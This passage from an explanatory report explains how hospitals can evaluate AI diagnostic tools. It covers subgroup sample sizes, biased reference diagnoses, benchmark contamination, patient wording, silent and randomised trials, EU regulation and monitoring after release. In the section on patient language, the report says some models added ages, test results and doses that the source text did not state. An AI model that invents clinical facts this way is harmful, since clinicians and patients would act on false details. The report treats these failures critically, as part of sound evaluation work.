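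The hospital should report specificity in the same way, along with the share of patients for whom the tool gave no answer. To check calibration in a small group, it can compare the number of cases the tool predicted with the number that occurred. Suppose the probabilities the tool gave to one group add up to 160 expected cases, and 139 occurred. The ratio of observed to expected cases is 0.87, with an interval of about 0.74 to 1.02, so the tool probably overestimates the risk in that group, but chance could explain the difference. Errors in low-risk and high-risk patients can cancel out and leave the ratio close to 1, so larger groups also need a comparison at each level of predicted risk.

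### How many patients each subgroup needs

The uncertainty in sensitivity depends on the number of patients who have the disease. If the hospital expects a sensitivity p and wants to know it to within d either way, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 patients. Walston and colleagues get the same number from a slightly different formula.

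At the Belgian hospital, 5% of patients have a time-critical cause, so finding 139 cases requires 2,780 patients from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 4% of attendances, the hospital must search 69,500 records. A department with 5,000 of these attendances a year would need 14 years to collect that many. The same 2,780 patients are far more than enough to measure specificity. About 2,640 of them have no time-critical cause, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within about one percentage point.

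The hospital can measure accuracy without running the tool on all 69,500 records. Sensitivity depends only on patients with the disease, so the hospital can search several years of records for such patients in the small group and run the tool on those. It can measure specificity on a recent sample. However, older cases resemble current practice less.

Published studies often fall short of these numbers. One study in the review by Walston and colleagues tested software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays at health facilities in Lesotho and South Africa, and found an overall sensitivity of 90%. The study covered 553 men and 679 women, about one in ten of whom had tuberculosis. At that rate, it needed about 1,400 of each sex to measure sensitivity separately for men and women. With roughly 60 cases per sex, each estimate would be uncertain by seven or eight percentage points either way.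 Of 21 tuberculosis data sets in the review, 14 were probably too small to measure sensitivity separately by sex.

Showing that two groups differ takes more patients than measuring one of them. If the true sensitivities are a and b, with average m, each group needs

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.8416 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²

patients with the disease. This gives the test 80% power, which means it would detect a real gap of that size four times out of five.

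| True sensitivities | Ill patients in each group | All patients in each group, at 5% prevalence | Attendances, if the smaller group is 4% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 75% | 100 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 3,980 | 99,500 |
| 90% and 85% | 686 | 13,720 | 343,000 |

These figures assume that the two groups are the same size. When the hospital compares a 4% minority with everyone else, the larger group is 24 times as big, so chance has almost no effect on its result. Detecting a difference between 85% and 90% then takes about 332 ill patients from the minority instead of 686. Reaching that number would still take 166,000 attendances, or 33 years at the same department. A single hospital can therefore find a large failure in a small group but can't rule out a five-point gap.

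Language models cannot make up for missing patients by simulating them. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four models fill in mental-health questionnaires as people from 120 demographic groups. Almost all of the responses that suggested depression were individually plausible, and 97.3% satisfied a formal diagnostic rule. But 18.2% of the simulated people reached the score at which doctors consider treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults. Real differences between Black and White Americans shrank in two models and vanished or reversed in the other two.

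### Combined traits, many comparisons and several hospitals

A tool can work for women overall and for older patients overall but fail older women. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed only the patient's stated sex and race in real triage records. GPT-4o mini rated women as slightly more urgent than men on average, 2.65 against 2.76 on a scale where 1 is the most urgent. Ratings ranged more widely across combinations of sex and race, from 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women to 3.05 for White men.

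Testing every combination of patient characteristics is impractical. Two sexes, three age bands, four ethnic groups and two languages make 48 combinations. At 139 cases each, the Belgian hospital would need 6,672 time-critical cases, or more than 133,000 patients, even if all the combinations were equally common. It should test a few combinations chosen for medical reasons, such as women over 75, whose heart attacks more often occur without chest pain. Statisticians can also fit a model that estimates accuracy for all 48 at once and pulls the results for small groups towards the average. This reduces random error but can make a real failure in a small group look less serious.

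The number of subgroups also affects how to interpret the results. A hospital looking for accuracy gaps between groups should correct for the number of comparisons, as in the bias audit. A hospital that will accept the tool only if every group meets a minimum standard doesn't need this correction, because one failure is enough to reject the tool, so testing more groups doesn't give a bad tool more chances to pass. However, it does make a good tool more likely to fail in some group by chance.

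Hospitals that pool their cases to enlarge a small group should also compare their separate results. If the tool catches 27 of 30 cases from one ethnic group at each of four hospitals, and 12 of 20 at a fifth, the pooled sensitivity is 86% (120 of 140), even though sensitivity at the fifth hospital is only 60%. Pooling can also make a hospital's problem look like a problem with a patient group. If the tool does worse on short triage notes, and most Congolese patients attend the one hospital that writes them, the tool will seem to do worse for Congolese patients everywhere. Comparing Congolese patients with other patients at the same hospital avoids this mistake.

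Some groups will stay too small to measure accuracy reliably, whatever the hospitals do. Alderman and colleagues recommend saying so openly, explaining why the accuracy figure is missing, and planning how to manage the risk. For the chest-pain tool, that could mean telling doctors that nobody knows how well it works for patients who need an interpreter.

### When the recorded diagnosis is wrong

A large sample does not correct for biased reference diagnoses. Doctors find only the heart attacks they look for, and they look harder in some patients than in others. In this invented example, two groups each include 100 patients who really had a heart attack.

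| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks that doctors found and recorded | 95 | 70 |
| All heart attacks that the tool flagged | 85 | 65 |
| Recorded heart attacks that the tool flagged | 84 | 60 |
| True sensitivity | 85% | 65% |
| Measured sensitivity | 88% | 86% |

The true gap is 20 points, but the test measures less than three because the tool and the doctors tend to miss the same patients, those with unusual symptoms. The calculation leaves out heart attacks that both missed. The test also counts the tool's five flags for unrecorded heart attacks in group B as false alarms, so a tool that was better than the doctors at recognising heart attacks in group B would look worse than it is.

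Before comparing accuracy between groups, the hospital should count how often each group was tested. If 95% of men with chest pain had a troponin test and only 80% of women did, the system's sensitivities for men and women are not comparable. Alderman and colleagues point out that a group may have fewer scans for several reasons, including barriers to care and risk calculators that use ethnicity. The tests themselves can also be biased. Pulse oximeters overestimate the oxygen level of people with darker skin. A laboratory that applied the men's troponin limit to everyone would have recorded some women's raised results as normal.

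The best remedy for uneven testing is to give every eligible patient the same tests for a few months, but this costs money and requires a prospective study. With past records, the hospital can count return visits and deaths in the following month, including those at other hospitals, and have doctors review a random sample of the patients who were never tested.

The reference standard may also measure something other than illness. In Lee and colleagues' Boston data, the "correct" urgency level was the one the triage nurse had assigned, which may have been wrong, so the study measured agreement with nurses. In their Korean data, experts determined each level afterwards.

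### Exam questions and remembered cases

Vendors often quote scores on exam questions, which need no patient records and are easy to mark. But the question writer has already selected the relevant findings, left out most distractions and made sure that one answer is right, which makes the questions easier than real cases. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave the correct urgency level in 78.7% of practice cases from a triage handbook, but in only 56.8% of real cases from Boston and 52.0% of those from Korea.

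Medical exams also reflect the country that sets them. Olatunji and colleagues (2024) collected about 15,000 questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries for the AfriMed-QA benchmark. The 30 models they tested did clearly worse on its multiple-choice questions than on American ones, and small models that a clinic could run on its own equipment struggled to reach a pass mark. Newer models have probably improved, but a high score on the American exam is poor evidence of a model's accuracy for patients in Lagos or Nairobi. Even a high score on AfriMed-QA would not show that a model can diagnose from a real clinical note.

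The test questions may also have been in a model's training data. MedQA, a widely used collection of American exam questions, has been public since 2020. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, a study of patients' language, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) asked models to rewrite altered versions of MedQA cases. The models sometimes added ages, test results or doses that the altered text did not state, and 12% of these added values matched the original question. Some matches could be good guesses, but the models probably recalled at least some of them from the original questions.

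The hospital's own unpublished notes are a cleaner test if the vendor has not trained on them, and notes written after the model's training ended are cleaner still. TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for language-model studies, requires researchers to give the date the model's training ended and the dates of the oldest and newest text in the test, so readers can check whether any of the test text was written before training ended.

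### When patients speak for themselves

Exam questions also describe illness in a doctor's words. To measure how much this matters, Singh and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each of 1,000 MedQA cases three times, in clinical language, in the words of a patient with money and work problems, and in the words of a patient who describes illness through family, tradition and metaphor. A second pass checked that each retelling kept every original fact, and three physicians who reviewed 300 retellings found no fact missing or changed.

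Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions. On average they were right in 63.5% of cases in clinical language, 54.6% in the version about money and work, and 53.1% in the cultural version. The patient versions lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0), and all 12 models did worse. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia reported not seeing "phantoms or spirits". Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis when the case said in clinical language that the patient had no hallucinations, but 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for causing hallucinations, when they read the patient's words instead.

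The style of speech may not be the only cause of the gap. The patient versions were more than twice as long and usually added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The model that wrote them was also set to produce more random output. Singh and colleagues found that neither length nor added detail explained the gap. In 84 cases, the patient version contained the whole original question, and the models still lost 6.8 points. However, a model imitated the patients' voices, and nobody from the communities concerned checked them. The study shows that the models are sensitive to the way a case is told, but the loss with real patients could be larger or smaller.

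Instructing the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking closed only 14% of the gap, mostly by making them less accurate on the clinical version. Having the same model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary worked better. Among the 11 models that could do this, the gap fell from 9.8 points to 4.7, and accuracy on the patient versions rose by 3.9 points. The summaries were still unsafe, because 34% of those made from patient versions gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically eight years off.

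A triage nurse does much the same rewriting by hand, so the two hospitals' tool may be less exposed to this problem than a consumer chatbot that reads the patient's own messages. But nurses often quote patients, especially when the story is confusing. The hospitals could mark the notes in their test set that are mostly the patient's words and report the tool's accuracy on them separately.

### Other hospitals, other years and missing entries

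Models are often less accurate at a new site than where they were first tested. The best-known example predates language models. Epic, which makes the record system that Saint-Luc uses, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the model reached only 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

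Language models might transfer better, since they do not learn from a single hospital's records. Lee and colleagues tested this on two kinds of shift. For a shift in time, they trained on 10,000 Boston patients from 2014–2016 and tested on 1,000 from 2017–2019, choosing the sample to include incomplete records. For a shift in place, they trained on 689 patients from one Korean hospital and tested on 580 from another. Both Korean hospitals are urban and academic, so a move to a rural hospital would be a harder test. They compared GPT-4o with XGBoost and BioBERT. GPT-4o's prompt included either no examples or the 40 most similar past cases. XGBoost, a conventional statistical method, used vital signs and other structured data. BioBERT, an older, small medical language model, also used the patient's main complaint.

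| System | Boston, later years | Korea, another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 59.3% | 35.1% |
| BioBERT with vital signs | 67.9% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o without examples | 56.8% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar past cases | 67.8% | 71.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust than conventional methods. The Korean figures support this, but in Boston the older BioBERT did as well as GPT-4o with examples and much better than GPT-4o without examples. The 71.8% is also doubtful, because the paper reports that the same system rated 21.2% of Korean patients too urgent and 18.0% not urgent enough, which leaves only about 61% correct. Even 61% would be the best result in that column. The figures are averages over complete and incomplete records, so they do not show how much each missing entry reduces accuracy.

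When given no examples, GPT-4o rated 31.8% of the Boston patients as less urgent than the reference rating and 35.2% of the Korean patients as more urgent. Part of this gap must come from the two countries' different triage scales and the way each reference was set. Whatever the cause, a cut-off that suits Boston could trigger too many alarms in a Korean department, and one chosen in Korea could miss urgent patients in Boston.

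For similar reasons, the Belgian hospital cannot rely on the American hospital's results. Its notes are in French and Dutch, with their own abbreviations, and fewer of its patients have a time-critical cause. It should report accuracy separately for each language, because a model trained mostly on English may handle one better than the other. Evaluators also need to repeat the subgroup analysis over time, because a new troponin test changes what a "normal" value means, and Alderman and colleagues warn that the groups at risk may change over the years.

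The hospital can test the effect of missing data directly by copying complete notes, deleting one item at a time, such as the medication list or the blood pressure, and measuring how far sensitivity falls. It should then check which groups' notes lack those items most often. If patients who speak neither French nor Dutch usually arrive without a medical history on file, a tool that depends on the history will be less accurate for them, even if it gives the same answer for identical notes.

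### What the standards require, and how often studies comply

Researchers have agreed on several standards for studies of this kind, but the standards differ widely in what they require on subgroups.

| Standard | Purpose | What it requires on subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Choosing, documenting and using health data | Groups chosen in advance; results for each with intervals; comparison between groups and with the overall result |
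| TRIPOD-LLM | Reporting studies of language models | A description of the patients and a discussion of fairness; no item requires results by subgroup |
| STARD-AI | Reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy | Planned and exploratory analyses kept apart; details of bias and fairness tests "if undertaken" |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging the quality of prediction studies | A judgement on whether the data represent the intended patients, and on algorithmic bias |

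*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items and 50 subitems. It is strong on the details needed to repeat a test of a language model, such as the model's version, the prompts and, for a closed model, the date of the test, but a study could follow every item without reporting any results for women.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added or changed 18 items in an older standard for diagnostic tests. Researchers must state whether their patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series, how they chose the sample size, and how precise their estimates are. They must report assessments of bias and fairness only "if undertaken", so a team that never looked for bias has nothing to report.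 One completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, from a study of a diagnostic model that used acoustic data, has page references beside most of the items on methods and results, but the lines for sample size and for bias and fairness are blank.

Readers use PROBAST+AI to decide how far to trust a published prediction model. It has 34 questions, 18 of them about evaluation, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied it. The questions cover the patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis, and a single "no" or "probably no" marks that part of an evaluation as at high risk of bias. Another review, *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models*, notes that the new version adds criteria on algorithmic bias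 and on how well the data represent patients. Readers could apply most of these questions to the chest-pain tool's flags, but the questions fit a ranked list of diagnoses less well, because such a list does not predict a single outcome.

STANDING Together comes closest to the plan the two hospitals need, but its recommendations are voluntary, and Alderman and colleagues present them as prompts for inquiry rather than a checklist.

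Figures on compliance come mostly from radiology, where hospitals have used commercial AI for longer. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies that tested 252 commercial products on outside patients. Of these, 392 described the patients by sex, age or ethnicity. Only 77 of the 545 (14%) gave both the results and the number of patients for any such group, and only eight did so for ethnicity. Newer studies were no more likely to report subgroup results, and manufacturers' funding made no clear difference. One author searched for and selected the studies, so the counts may contain errors, but not enough to explain the shortfall.

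Official documents in Japan are no better. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no accuracy figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the approved products it examined. Three had results by make of scanner, and one of these detected 65% of lung nodules on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool will therefore rarely find the subgroup results it needs already published, and should request them from the vendor before signing a contract. It should also ask for the number of ill patients behind each percentage. Of the 67 radiology studies that reported accuracy by age, 27 did not give the number of patients in each age group, so a reader cannot tell whether a figure of 90% is based on ten patients or many more.

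## Testing in live clinics and monitoring after release

A tool that does well on past records can still fail in a working emergency department, because old records cannot show what doctors will do with its list of possible diagnoses. Hospitals can test this while exposing patients to the tool gradually, starting with a silent trial and moving to supervised use, a randomised trial and then general release. Monitoring continues for as long as anyone uses the tool.

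### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its output. For the chest-pain tool, hospital software would send each note to the model straight after triage and store the ranked list in a file that the emergency doctors could not open. Other doctors would later establish each patient's true diagnosis, as in the test on past records. This counts as evaluation under privacy law because the output plays no part in the patient's care.

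Live notes differ from archived ones. A nurse may finish a note after the doctor has seen the patient, or the record system may send it without the vital signs. Testing in a live clinic also lets the hospital measure how long the tool takes on a busy evening and how often it fails to answer.

*The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes a silent trial of a model for kidney problems in infants at a Toronto children's hospital. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, no better than guessing. The trial patients differed from the development patients in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

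If the Belgian hospital sees 5,000 eligible patients a year, a three-month silent trial would cover about 1,250 of them, including about 62 with a time-critical cause. If the tool's true sensitivity were 90%, the measured sensitivity would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The trial would therefore detect a large drop in performance like the one in Toronto, but could miss a small decline. It would also show the workload, which would be about two flagged patients a day at the sensitivity and specificity of the earlier example.

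Before the silent trial starts, the hospital must decide what happens if the tool lists aortic dissection for a patient whom the doctors are about to send home. If nobody reads the lists until the trial ends, that patient could die even though the tool had listed the correct diagnosis. A doctor outside the treating team could read the flags within the hour and phone the department when one looks convincing. The trial would then not be fully silent, but the hospital could log the calls and analyse those patients separately. This seems the better choice for conditions that kill within hours.

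### Supervised use

Supervised use shows how patients and clinicians respond to the output while someone is ready to intervene. Google's AMIE, which interviews patients by text, entered supervised use in 2025 at a Boston primary care clinic belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE about their symptoms up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary.

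A doctor watched every patient's chat with AMIE over a video call. The doctor had to stop the chat if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if AMIE seriously upset the patient, if its advice could do clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After a pilot with ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data before continuing.

No supervisor stopped a chat. Supervisors spoke to patients three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

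Zero stops in 100 chats is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each chat has a probability p of needing a stop, the chance that n chats all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no stops solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, so at that rate AMIE would have needed about 43 stops if every patient had used it. Halfway through, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. Each version handled only 50 chats without a stop, so its true rate could be as high as about 6%. Showing that fewer than one chat in 1,000 needs a stop would take about 3,000 chats without one.

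The 3/n rule also assumes that future patients resemble those in the study, but the AMIE patients were a selected group. Clinic staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care. They had a single complaint, spoke mainly English, used the clinic's online portal and owned a computer, since the study did not allow phones. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. About half of the participants were under 50, whereas more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60. The result is therefore little evidence of how the system would perform with, for example, an 80-year-old with chest pain.

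AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and its first suggestion was right in 55 (56%). Doctors who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The 90% may be somewhat too high because the clinicians had received AMIE's list before the visit, and in 52 cases the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test.

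In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians completed for the study, they reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before seeing the patient. A silent trial could not have revealed this problem, which matters because even an accurate list does not help if the doctor has not read it. For the chest-pain tool, the hospital could begin with a few volunteer doctors and have a senior colleague review each patient before discharge. The volunteers and the senior colleagues would record whether they had read the list and whether it changed anything.

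### The Kenyan randomised trial

Unlike supervised use, a randomised trial has a comparison group, so it can show whether patients do better with the tool than without it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran one of the first large trials of a language model to measure patient outcomes. It took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in medicine, see most of the patients there.

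The tool, AI Consult, ran GPT-4o inside the clinics' record system. As the officer filled in the record, the software sent it to the model without the patient's identifiers, then showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice on diagnosis and treatment. Red meant a critical concern. Officers could ignore any signal.

The researchers randomised the 103 officers instead of the patients, because an officer who had learned from the tool would carry that knowledge over to patients seen without it. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025 the officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days, and a panel of family doctors then decided whether treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which officers had the tool. Failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher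 level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw counts show 1.5 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool than without it. After adjustment for the officer and the clinic, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 with the tool. The odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference was not statistically significant. The direction probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without, while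 at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics regardless of who gives it, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool.

The adjusted interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which excludes all but a very small harm if the adjustment is right. The raw counts alone would allow up to about seven more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely, but the evidence against one is not strong. They designed the trial to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10, and the adjusted interval includes a reduction of that size. The interval for the odds ratio, which comes from a different model, stops just short of a halving. The trial also lost track of 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other, which could change the result because only about 100 patients in each group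 had a failure.

Officers with the tool kept better records. When the panel rated 2,000 notes without knowing which group they came from, notes written with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. Some of this gain may reflect better writing more than better care, because officers could copy the tool's text into the record. Rates of correct antibiotic and malaria prescribing did not differ between the groups. Antibiotic costs fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, but the researchers added that comparison after the trial.

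The panel also examined 1,000 of the red alerts. It judged the advice mostly or definitely safe in 91.8% of cases and somewhat or clearly unsafe in 4.2%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel thought their choice justified in only 28.4%. The officers seem to have set good advice aside more often than they accepted bad advice, which is the error automation bias causes. This could be one reason better advice did not lead to better outcomes. Another is that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, as one of the researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

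The tool's effect did not differ detectably between children and adults, night and day, weekends and weekdays, or patients with and without the conditions that the trial tracked closely, such as hypertension. These comparisons could have revealed only very large differences. About seven failures would be expected among the 356 patients seen at night, and about three among the 136 patients over 55. The trial therefore included almost no one from the age group most at risk from chest pain, and it excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment. The paper gives no results by income, language or ethnicity.

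The Kenyan result may not apply to the American and Belgian hospitals, because their doctors have more training than clinical officers and current models are stronger than GPT-4o. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda Health. OpenAI gave Penda free computing and technical help but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

A trial of the chest-pain tool would have to be larger still. If doctors miss 10% of time-critical causes at the first visit, that means five patients in every 1,000 at the Belgian hospital. Detecting a halving of that rate with 80% power takes about 18,700 patients. Randomising doctors makes patients in the same group more alike, so the Kenyan team multiplied its sample by 1.5. The same allowance brings the total to about 28,000 patients, which would take one hospital more than five years, so several hospitals would have to run the trial together. Rarer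 outcomes require even more patients. In Kenya, detecting a modest effect on deaths and admissions would have required more than 100,000.

### When a tool needs an EU certificate

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. A program that only stores or searches documents is not a device, but one that ranks the likely causes of a patient's chest pain almost certainly is. Software that informs diagnosis falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do and how far the software influences that decision. Devices in these classes must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state, before they can carry the CE mark and be sold in the EU.

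A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients can avoid review by a notified body through the exemption for in-house devices, as Saint-Luc in Brussels did. The hospital must not pass the device to another organisation, and it must be able to explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. This will become harder to explain as vendors release more certified products.

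Prof. Valmed, a language-model assistant for doctors, received its CE mark in March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues, in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three patients from published case reports. The patients had rare or difficult inflammatory diseases, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

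| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Physicians who used Prof. Valmed were more than twice as fast but not significantly more accurate, although the right diagnosis was among their three diagnoses ten percentage points more often. With about 120 answers in each group, the trial was also too small to rule out a gain or loss of about ten points in first diagnoses. Prof. Valmed alone put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, the same rate as the physicians who used it.

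Physicians in the Prof. Valmed group were 57% confident on average after using the system, although only a third of their first diagnoses were right. This overconfidence matters more than the time saved, since a doctor who is too sure of a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one. The trial used written cases, so it could not measure any effect on patients. A CE mark means a device meets the legal requirements for its stated purpose, but a buyer still needs separate evidence that doctors diagnose better with it.

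### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act adds a second set of duties to those in device law for "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for accuracy and human oversight. A diagnostic tool can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to assess it. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a summary of EU guidance, this includes every device in class IIa, IIb or III. In-house devices would appear to fall outside Article 6(1), because no notified body assesses them. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, including triage of emergency patients, whether or not the system is a device.

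The amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 set these dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where device law already protects patients equally well |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III, including emergency triage |
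| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in products that need a notified body, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if already in use |

Emergency triage software that is not a medical device therefore comes under the earlier date, 2 December 2027. The date is less clear for triage software that is a device. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) interprets the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as applying both routes, in which case the earlier date would apply. But a sentence from the same draft, quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, places triage devices that meet the conditions of Article 6(1) under that route, which points to August 2028. The July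 amendments settle only the assessment procedure, which is the one under device law. A hospital should plan for December 2027 until the Commission or a court says otherwise.

The device date applies to the chest-pain tool unless the department uses its flags for triage. A hospital that changed a tool's purpose in this way could also take on the duties of a provider. The same can happen to a hospital that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank diagnoses, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The chatbot's developer would normally have to supply documentation and technical help, unless it had clearly prohibited customers from turning its product into a high-risk system, so the hospital should read the developer's terms before setting up the chatbot.

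If a vendor lawfully sells the chest-pain tool before the relevant date, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only once the vendor significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. A hospital that buys in early 2028 could receive a tool that nobody has assessed under the Act, but it can ask in the contract for the documents the Act would otherwise require.

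These rules may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the AI requirements for medical devices into device law, as the EU already does for cars.

### What to monitor after release

After release, the system reaches patients and doctors whom the trials left out, and the researchers are no longer monitoring it. A hospital can limit the risk by starting with one shift or site and expanding only if the results hold up. If it randomizes the order in which sites get the system, it can also compare sites that have it with sites still waiting.

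Accuracy becomes harder to measure once doctors see the output. A doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" on the list orders a scan, which finds clots that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Patients whom the tool cleared get fewer scans, so its misses are less likely to be found. Measured sensitivity can then rise even though the tool has not improved. To find the missed cases, the hospital can use the same checks as on past records, including return visits and deaths within 30 days. If its ethics committee agrees, it could also hide the list from doctors for a small random share of patients, as in the silent trial.

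Even good monitoring detects problems slowly at a single hospital. The Belgian department sees about 21 time-critical cases a month, and at 90% sensitivity the tool would miss about two of them. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever it finds six or more misses in a month. If sensitivity stayed at 90%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 1.5% of months. If sensitivity fell to 75%, the hospital would investigate in about 43% of months, so it would need a little over two months on average to notice the decline. The 30-day follow-up would add another month.

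Small subgroups have too few cases for an alarm of this kind, so doctors should read every missed case in them individually.

Hospitals can measure the override rate, the share of cases in which the doctor departs from the tool's advice, without waiting for patient outcomes. The rate is hard to interpret alone. A rate near zero may mean that the tool is excellent or that doctors have stopped checking it, and a high rate may mean that the tool is poor or that doctors ignore good advice, as the Kenyan officers often did. The hospital should have senior doctors judge a random sample of overrides and acceptances each month. It should also compare override rates between groups of patients. If doctors reject heart attack warnings more often for women than for men, care may be unfair even if the tool is fair.

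Incident reports catch problems that the statistics miss, such as a list generated from another patient's note. Staff need a way to report a problem from the screen where they see it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes death, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory tool could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. Under European device law, the manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. American hospitals must report deaths linked to a medical device to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days.

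### When the vendor changes the model

Test results for one model version may not carry over to the next. AMIE's developers expected to lose little accuracy by switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 50 patients on each model were too few to confirm this. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time because it applies to one version of GPT-4o.

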